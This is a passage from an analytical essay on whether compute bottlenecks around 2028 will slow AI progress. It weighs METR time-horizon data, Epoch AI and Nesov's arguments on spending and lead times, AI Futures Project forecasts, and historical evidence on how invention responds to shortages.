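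Time horizon levels were especially uncertain in early 2026. METR warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

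A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues start from may therefore result from how the horizon is measured.

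The more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's new tasks include some that need judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

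AI may still be several years away from completing ordinary, untidy month-long projects. A slowdown in 2028 would delay this milestone much more than it would delay success on month-long tasks in METR's tests.

### Waiting for larger clusters

Whitfill and colleagues derived their slowdown from one company's spending plans. In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI derived a similar slowdown by estimating what a company has to wait for at each level of investment in compute.

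| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

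Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow growth because the returns are too uncertain for investors to commit all the money at once. Investors are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one, so each round adds another wait for construction. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the waits to delay it until around 2035.

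Progress would be delayed by less than those five years suggest, because chips also improve. To reach a trillion dollars in ten years, spending would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, compute growth falls from about 3.1-fold to 2.1-fold a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would then grow at about two-thirds of its old pace.

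Epoch AI's headline figure is a year of extra lead time for each tenfold increase, but it thinks the effect could plausibly be half as large. It also notes that companies can shorten the waits, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Finally, it notes that its argument applies to a company's total stock of compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips, although that leaves fewer for experiments.

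Since then, spending has grown faster than the essay assumed. Epoch AI later estimated that compute spending was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Investors apparently didn't need to wait for each round's results, perhaps because revenue from existing models was growing so quickly. But companies do have to wait for turbines and transformers, and those that ordered equipment in 2026 will feel the delays at the end of the decade.

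### When the money stops growing

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, makes a starker argument based on budgets. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and the system planned for Abilene in 2026 would be about 160 times as powerful, a growth rate of 3.55-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from spending more. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

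Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement remains. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov also expects data to run short at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models train best on far more text per active parameter than ordinary models do. Nesov estimates that the largest training run possible on a 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly five times the usable stock of public text.

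Readers of the post disputed how severe the slowdown would be. One estimated that chip production would still grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. The reader also thought Nvidia's profit margins would collapse once demand stopped growing, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that lower margins could save at most about three years, and only once.

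Another commenter argued that progress would lag behind the slowdown in compute, because people take time to learn to use larger systems and researchers with a fixed number of chips don't run out of good ideas immediately. The commenter guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its old rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this adjustment takes only months. Their equations allow either result, since the rate halves in about nine months if λ is 1 and in a little over two years if λ is a third. The slower adjustment would sustain algorithmic progress for a few years, but it would not replace the compute that developers had expected to add, so a goal three years away would still be delayed.

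The argument depends on a spending cap that nobody has reached yet. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI computing, though a single $770 billion system would take most of that. Training compute has also proved a poor guide to a model's ability. Nesov expected the Abilene system to be able to train models with about 4e27 FLOP in 2026, at least 40 times what most of that year's Claude models used.

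### Forecasts that include automation

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting very fast progress, but its model includes limits on compute. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon and adjusts for growth in compute and staff, the supply of experiments, and AI systems that speed up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in the group's December 2025 revision, assuming slower growth of compute and staff delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by about a year, and counting experimental compute as an input to research delayed it by about another year.

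Those two years are half the delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for month-long tasks, although the two models measure different things. In the AI Futures model, AI systems do more and more of the research, and each doubling of the time horizon tends to take less effort than the last. With forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, replacing this accelerating trend with a plain exponential one moved the forecast for automated coding from 2029 to 2034, so the assumed shape of the trend mattered more than the limits on compute.

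The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which followed METR's study of Anthropic, forecast that AI systems able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The group read METR's results as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance by November.

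If they are right, research automation would arrive before the slowdown that Nesov, Epoch AI or Whitfill and colleagues describe. A bottleneck in 2028 would limit what automated researchers could do afterward, but would not delay their arrival. However, the group badly misjudged the pace in August and may be misjudging it again, in either direction. Much of the evidence also comes from one company whose compute was growing quickly.

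*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes more narrowly that the strongest views about bottlenecks are ruled out, because extra labour roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without the research running out of compute. This speedup doesn't rule out a limit at four or ten times the old speed, which Davidson always considered more likely, or show how much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs.

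### A worked example

A hypothetical example can illustrate how invention affects the delay. Suppose compute normally grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. A goal three years away then needs 12³, or about 1,700, times as much effective compute. Now suppose compute growth falls to 2-fold a year and stays there.

| How algorithms respond | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to reach the goal | Share of loss recovered |
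|---|---|---|---|
| They slow in proportion to compute | 1.7× | 6.0 | −79% |
| They stay on trend | 3× | 4.2 | 0% |
| They improve 15 percent faster | 3.5× | 3.8 | 24% |
| They improve 63 percent faster | 6× | 3.0 | 100% |

The percentages in the first column compare logarithmic growth rates, so 15 percent faster improvement means a yearly gain of 3^1.15 times. The number of years is 3 × log 12 divided by the logarithm of the new yearly growth in effective compute.

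Without any response from inventors, the bottleneck causes a 14-month delay. A 15 percent response shortens it by about four months. If researchers also slow down because their experiments need chips, the delay is three years, so compute's effect on research matters far more here than a modest increase in invention. A shelved technique that gave a one-time doubling of efficiency would shorten the delay by about five months if algorithms otherwise stayed on trend.

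A full response also has to come quickly. If algorithms stay on trend for two years and only then improve 6-fold a year, the goal arrives about seven months late. In a more severe slowdown, with compute growing only 1.4-fold a year as in Nesov's forecast, the goal takes 5.2 years if algorithms stay on trend and 12.4 if they slow in proportion. Algorithms would have to improve almost twice as fast as normal, in log terms, to keep to the original date.

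### Could a shortage make algorithms improve 63 percent faster?

Patenting rose by very different amounts after past shortages. During the American Civil War, patenting on the machinery most useful for Indian cotton ran at 3.5 times its pre-war rate, far more than a 63 percent rise, but Chinese companies that lost American components in 2007 filed only 41 percent more patents. The response to energy prices was weaker still. At Popp's price elasticity of patenting, 0.354, the price of compute would have to rise about fourfold to increase patenting by 63 percent, and half of that increase would take 3.7 years, longer than the three years left to reach the goal in the example.

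A fourfold price rise is conceivable. After three years in the example, developers have an eighth of the compute they expected, and in Acemoglu's model a shortage that large could raise the price far more than fourfold. So if patents and algorithmic progress were the same thing, the strong claim would look possible.

The comparison is far too generous, because a patent count measures how many inventions people make in a year, while algorithmic progress measures how fast efficiency grows. If developers permanently put 63 percent more effort into algorithms, progress in the research equation above speeds up at first and then falls back towards its old rate, because the extra work uses up the easier ideas sooner. With λ/β at 0.95, the algorithms end up about 1.6 times better than they would have been. But compute falls a further factor of two behind its old trend each year, so the extra effort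 makes up for only about eight months of the shortfall.

For algorithms to keep improving 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, research effort would have to grow about 6.6-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. The energy and cutoff studies found a higher level of patenting for a few years, usually followed by a decline, but none found growth like that.

Many of the extra energy patents also came from moving inventors out of other work. A developer short of compute would gain less from moving researchers, because most of them already work on getting better models out of the chips it has. It can move people from methods that need scale to methods that don't, but measured algorithmic progress already includes both.

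Patent counts are also a poor measure of how much of the scarce input inventions save. After the wartime surge in patents, British mills got only 5 to 8 percent more yarn from each pound of Indian cotton. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, includes every gain in efficiency, whether it comes from a new idea, better training data or an unpatented trade secret.

Finally, AI researchers need the scarce chips for their experiments, so a shortage would slow their research. Even a response as strong as the one to the cotton shortage would have to make up for that slowdown before it shortened the delay.
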